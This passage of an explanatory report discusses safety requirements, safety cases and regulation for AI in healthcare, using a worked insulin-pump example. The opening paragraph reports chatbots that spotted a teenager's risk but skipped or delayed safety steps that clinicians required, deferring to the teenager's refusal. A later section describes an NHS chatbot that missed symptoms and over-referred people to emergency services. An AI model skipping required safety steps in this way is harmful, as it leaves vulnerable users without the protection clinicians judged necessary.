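Chatbots face the same conflict between respecting a refusal and keeping someone safe. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that some chatbots record before they reply. Sometimes a chatbot identified a risk but skipped or delayed a step the clinicians' criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused help. The automatic judge gave 68% of those replies a failing grade. A psychiatrist whose first priority is to keep the teenager in the conversation might defend some of them.

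*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published trial with non-technical people among these sources. The participants were two engineers, a doctor, a safety analyst, and one specialist each in law, ethics, philosophy and psychology. The eight wrote 233 rules, and a solver helped identify 40 problems, which could include conflicts, redundant rules and gaps that still allowed harm. People without technical training can therefore write rules precise enough to check, but they found it slow. The software didn't point out typing errors or undefined terms, and its reports included irrelevant detail that made the cause of a conflict hard to find.

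Kolyakov and colleagues then tried clearer reports with four people. All four resolved problems faster with the new version, but it also completed words automatically, and each person worked on different cases with each version. Resolving problems faster doesn't show that they chose better repairs. The listed participants in either trial included no carers and no older people who needed such a robot.

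Some conflicts are about values, and changing the timing won't resolve them. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a conflict between telling a caregiver that something is wrong and respecting the user's privacy. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that people have to negotiate such cases, and that there is no agreed point at which a set of rules is complete. They consider cancelling the project a good outcome if the stakeholders can't agree.

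### Does participation make systems safer?

Supporters of participation argue that affected people know about hazards that developers don't, and that anyone who bears a risk has a right to be heard. The hospital staff member who listed drugs mixed in sugar solution illustrates the first point. The neonatal unit that resolved most of the threats found by staff and parents before it moved to a new building provides stronger evidence, though it doesn't show how many injuries the exercise prevented. The argument about rights doesn't depend on such evidence, because patients would have a claim to be consulted about a machine that controls their insulin even if they identified no new hazard.

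One objection to consulting people is that it usually happens too late or has too little effect. That is a good reason to consult them earlier and give them more influence, but not to leave them out. People in the pump interviews said manufacturers have only occasional contact with users, often after something has gone wrong. The patients' wish for company didn't appear among York's six requirements. In the New Zealand hospitals, most of the threats followed up were still unresolved after three months.

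Others object that people's preferences are not evidence of safety. Some participants in the pump study assumed that any technology in use must be safe. Professionals' preferences can mislead too. The intensive-care doctors in the Imperial simulation rated the AI's explanations as useful, but hardly looked at them more when the advice was dangerous than when it was safe. The National Academies want manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, and treat public trust as a matter of informing people about risks and benefits. Under that approach, a pump would need the same tests however popular it was.

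The objection is right about questions of fact. Patients can't tell a developer how often a glucose sensor will fail. But tests can't establish whether a patient would accept slightly worse blood sugar control in return for more time with a nurse, and a developer has no special authority to decide that for the patient.

The size of any safety benefit from involving affected people in design is unknown, because none of the research described here tests it directly. A direct test would have several teams design the same device, some with affected people and some without, and then compare the hazards that remained.

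The National Academies also propose wider use of review boards, like those that approve research on human subjects, to examine the risks of a machine-learning system before it goes into use. Such a board could make developers respond to the people they consult. It could ask for a list of every concern that patients, staff and bystanders raised, with the resulting change or the reason for making none, and withhold approval until the developer had answered them all.

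## How do these requirements enter a safety case, and what happens when the system changes?

A hospital deciding whether to use the insulin pump needs the requirements, the test results, and an explanation of why those results mean that its own patients will be safe. A safety case provides this explanation. Hawkins and colleagues use a common definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for one stated use in one stated setting. A safety case for one ward therefore doesn't automatically cover another.

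Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, distinguish claims, evidence and arguments. For example, "Nurses can read the pump's alert" is a claim, and "14 of 15 nurses read it correctly in a trial" is evidence. The argument explains why the trial result applies to nurses on the ward. A claim such as "the pump is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers break it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Any claim they assert without support is an assumption.

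### From the pump to its learned component

AMLAS guides developers through the part of the safety case that covers a learned component. Its six stages are scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The first two turn what the whole system must do into requirements for the model. Suppose the pump includes a model that forecasts blood sugar. The figures below are invented.

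| Step | What the developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate | Take a safety requirement for the whole system and decide what each part must contribute | A patient whose blood sugar is about to fall too low must get treatment in time. The model warns of the fall, ordinary software sounds the alert, and a nurse treats the patient |
| Write | Turn the model's share into something a tester can measure | The model predicts at least 95% of falls below 4 millimoles per litre at least 30 minutes ahead, with at most one false warning per patient in a 12-hour shift. It also does this for patients on steroids and when a sensor reading is missing |
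| Validate | Check that a model meeting these requirements would make the whole system safe | Clinicians review the requirements, and the team runs a simulation with forecasts that only just meet them |
| Record | Write down the argument, the evidence and the assumptions | The team explains why it chose 30 minutes and states that it assumes a nurse is nearby |

At the first step, the requirement shouldn't depend on any particular technology or measure of accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues also want it to account for the human role, including people's tendency to over-rely on automation. If a nurse is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, the developers have to consider how often a nurse will actually catch them.

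The second step can lose important details, such as how dangerous each error is. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph speed sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30, although each counts as one error. The 95% figure above also counts every missed fall equally, so if severe falls make up less than 5% of all falls, the model could miss all of them and still pass. The team needs a separate, stricter requirement for severe falls.

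The model's requirements then lead to requirements for its training data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data, but hospitals would use the model for both sexes, so the developers should have specified a balance between them. For the pump, the hospital staff member's remark about drugs mixed in sugar solution could become a requirement that the training records state the fluid in which each drug was given.

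AMLAS explicitly assumes that the requirements for the whole pump are right, so a team could complete every stage of it for a model that warns nurses 30 minutes ahead, even if the nurses need an hour. The safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption, and most of the evidence from interviews belongs there.

Developers don't always make this connection to the wider system. In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) went through AMLAS with two healthcare companies, in three one-hour workshops each. One company's model helps to read mammograms, and the other's identifies patients likely to need unplanned care. Neither company explicitly derived its model's safety requirements from those of the wider system, and both mostly inferred safety from performance scores. Laher and colleagues conclude that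 AMLAS is useful for healthcare but should say more clearly where clinicians need to be involved. Their endorsement is weak evidence, because employees of both companies and one of the creators of AMLAS co-wrote the paper. Their admission that neither company had explicitly derived its requirements from the wider system is more convincing.

In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects supported by York's assurance programme. Only one, on AI for the Welsh Ambulance Service, was found to have applied a method for understanding the wider work system. This count seems strict, since the insulin pump project had used FRAM to study how staff give infusions. Even so, most of the projects had no such analysis to justify their system requirements.

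### A worked argument and a doubt that defeats it

The pump's safety case might include the claim that a nurse treats the patient in time when blood sugar is about to fall too low. The numbers are again invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows the main reasons why blood sugar falls on this ward | Interviews with nurses and pharmacists, and a hazard analysis | Nobody may have mentioned a rare cause |
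| The model warns staff 30 minutes ahead | Tests on past records and a computer simulation | New patients may differ from those in the records |
| Nurses understand the alert | A trial of the finished screen | Nurses may read more carefully in a trial than on a shift |
| Nurses respond within 10 minutes | 15 staged shifts, in which every nurse did so | As many as 18% of all nurses could still be slower |
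| Treatment works within 15 minutes | Clinical studies | Some patients may respond more slowly |

The argument that joins these claims is simple arithmetic. The response and the treatment take 25 minutes, which leaves five minutes to spare.

Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason to doubt such an argument a defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, while a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. Suppose a night nurse reads the argument and notices that all 15 staged shifts took place during the day, with one patient per nurse, and that everyone expected something to go wrong. This undercuts the claim about response times, because it removes the reason to trust the claim at night, though it doesn't show that night responses are slower. Suppose the ward's existing alarm records then show that a nurse covering for a colleague at night often takes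 20 minutes to respond. This rebuts the claim, because response and treatment would then take 35 minutes, which is five minutes too long.

More interviews or a better screen would not solve this problem. The hospital could require another nurse to cover breaks, or the developers could require a warning 45 minutes ahead. An earlier forecast is likely to be less accurate, though, so the model might exceed its limit on false warnings. Either way, they would have to repeat the staged shifts at night.

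There is no accepted way to calculate how much confidence remains after someone raises and answers a doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a research topic and expect that in many cases people will simply judge whether the doubt still matters. They also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. Ward staff who have never seen a safety case could help with this, because "How could this go wrong on your shift?" is easier to answer than "What are your safety requirements?"

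### What regulators ask about users

The most specific rules on testing with users come from the United States, where the main guidance is the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). Its 2016 edition recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users in the final (summative) validation test. The FDA treats groups as distinct if they do different tasks or if their characteristics would affect how they use the device. For the insulin pump, nurses, doctors and maintenance technicians would probably count as three groups, which would mean at least 45 participants. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the August 2026 revision left the core expectations for these tests unchanged.

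The 2016 text also describes how to run the test:

- Participants use the final design and carry out every critical task, meaning one in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Rare tasks count too if the harm would be serious.
- Conditions are realistic. They might include dim lighting, distractions or several alarms at once.
- Participants don't think aloud, because people don't do that at work.
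- They receive about the same training as real users, and some time passes before the test so that they can forget some of it.
- The manufacturer decides beforehand what counts as success. It does not use its own employees as participants, except in rare cases.

If nurses make dangerous mistakes in the test and the manufacturer proposes better training as the fix, it needs new data showing that the training works. The FDA prefers manufacturers to design a hazard out first, then add protective features such as alarms, and rely on instructions and training last. Three of York's six requirements for the pump concern training, the weakest form of protection in this ranking.

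Tests under these rules show whether people can use a finished device, but not whether its requirements were right. Testing 15 people per group will also usually miss a problem that affects one user in 100. According to *What is an appropriate sample size?*, IEC 62366-1, the international standard for designing medical devices that people can use safely, doesn't specify a number of participants. Manufacturers are still expected to match common practice.

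England has separate standards for manufacturers of health IT (DCB0129) and for the organisations that use it (DCB0160), and both require a clinical safety case. This suits the pump, because the manufacturer knows the model while the hospital knows the ward. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers must also appoint a clinical safety officer. The current versions date from 2018. In 11 focus groups held in 2025, participants identified AI governance as a critical gap and wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes into use. Health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, but recent legal changes mean future versions could be compulsory, including for suppliers. A public consultation on the standards closed in September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

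In the European Union, Article 9 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and test their systems. Under the text published by the European Commission, they must consider the likely context of use and the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer (here, the hospital). A provider would struggle to do this well without talking to hospital staff, but the article doesn't set a number of users to consult. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products such as medical devices. The later date would apply to the pump.

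### How a valid requirement stops being valid

A safety case describes a system and its surroundings at one point in time. Its argument depends on what Jackson calls D, the assumptions about the environment, and D can change even if the software does not.

A new ward is the most obvious change. The 10-minute response time might hold in intensive care but not on a ward where each nurse looks after eight patients. The patients may differ too. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. These are sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which depend on how many beds are free. The mammography company in Laher and colleagues' study tests its model at every new site and recalibrates it if necessary. This is a sensible check on the model, but it wouldn't show whether the new site has enough staff to act on the results.

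Staff habits can change more gradually. Preston and colleagues warn that autonomous technology in intensive care could take nurses away from the bedside. If nurses visit less often because the pump adjusts itself, they may take longer to notice that a patient has vomited and stopped feeding. The safety case might still rely on nurses noticing within minutes, which they did at the time of the interviews.

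Retraining the model on records from the ward can also teach it to withhold correct warnings. Suppose the pump warns that blood sugar will fall too low, and a nurse prevents this by giving glucose. The record then shows a warning but no fall, so the retrained model may treat the warning as a mistake and stop giving it in similar cases. To prevent this, the developers would need a requirement that the training data show what the nurse did, and a way to account for that action during retraining.

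Use with real patients can also reveal a missing requirement. Borycki, Peute and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System*, describe a chatbot that the NHS deployed in 2018 to give health advice and direct patients to online appointments with doctors. It misinterpreted what patients wrote, missed symptoms and gave inaccurate diagnostic advice. It also increased unnecessary use of emergency services, which may have delayed care for other people.

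When the chatbot missed symptoms, it may have broken requirements that the developers already had. The extra emergency visits seem more likely to result from a missing requirement, because a chatbot can meet a rule such as "never send an emergency patient home" by sending too many people to hospital. A second requirement could limit how often it sends people there unnecessarily. Emergency staff would be well placed to suggest this, although they are not the chatbot's users. The review describes the case in a few lines, without counts or the original requirements, so this explanation is only plausible.

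### Locking, planning and monitoring

The simplest response to change is to lock the model, so that the pump on the ward stays the same as the one tested. This prevents problems caused by retraining, but it also stops the model from improving, and the ward will change anyway.

A second option is to agree on some changes in advance. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

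A plan for the pump might allow the manufacturer to retrain the forecasting model twice a year. Each new version would have to predict at least 95% of falls on a fixed set of test records, do no worse for any listed group of patients, and stay within the limit on false warnings. The plan would not cover a higher maximum dose or use on a different type of ward. Such a plan controls the manufacturer's changes to the software, but it offers no protection if nurses start to respond more slowly.

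It can also be hard to tell whether a change to the software affects its users. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), in use since August, sorts applications into three categories. If a manufacturer improves the algorithm in software that detects abnormalities in the gut, without changing the interface, users, training or labelling, it needs to submit only a conclusion and a short summary on human factors. If a manufacturer replaces the monochrome screen on the device that programs an implanted infusion pump with a colour touchscreen, the FDA expects a full report with a new validation study.

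A retrained insulin model falls between these examples. The screen might look the same while the alerts come twice as often. Research Collective, a consultancy, notes that the FDA's revised definition of a user interface includes alarms and the device's logic. A change in when the pump alerts a nurse could therefore count as a change to the interface. The categories determine only what a manufacturer submits, so the manufacturer still has to decide whether the change requires new tests with nurses.

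The third option is to monitor the assumptions in the safety case. The pump can record when each alert sounds and when a nurse responds. Suppose the safety case allows 5% of responses to take longer than 10 minutes, and the ward has 40 alerts a month. On average, two responses a month will be late. The hospital could investigate whenever five or more are late in a month. If the true share is still 5%, this will happen by chance in about 5% of months. If it rises to 15%, the hospital has a 74% chance of noticing in the first month and a 93% chance within two. These figures assume that late responses are independent, but one badly staffed night could cause several at once, which would also be worth investigating.

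Logs can show that nurses are responding late to a pump's alert, but not why. The nurses may be busier, or they may have learned to ignore the alert. The reason determines whether the hospital needs more staff or the pump needs to give fewer false warnings, so someone has to go back to the ward to find out. The hospital and the manufacturer could agree in advance which events require a return visit.

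| Event | Assumption in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained model changes the number of alerts by more than a quarter | Nurses respond as they did in the trials | The staged shifts, before the new model reaches patients |
| The hospital wants to use the pump on another ward | A nurse can respond within 10 minutes | Interviews with that ward's staff, then a rehearsal there, including at night |
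| The pharmacy changes the fluid used for a common drug | The model knows how much sugar each patient receives | The computer simulation, and the check on the training data |
| Late responses pass the monthly limit | Staff have time to respond and take the alert seriously | Observation of several shifts, followed by interviews |
| A patient is harmed or nearly harmed in an unexpected way | The list of hazards covers the main dangers | The hazard analysis, with the staff who were there |

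*Recital 65* of the EU AI Act similarly describes risk management as a continuous process throughout a system's life. This process costs more than a single round of interviews and trials, and a hospital under pressure may postpone it. A trigger is more likely to work if the agreement also names who must act, sets a deadline, and states whether the pump stays in use in the meantime. The hospital can safely withdraw the pump only if its nurses can still manage insulin by hand, so it also has to check that they still have this skill.
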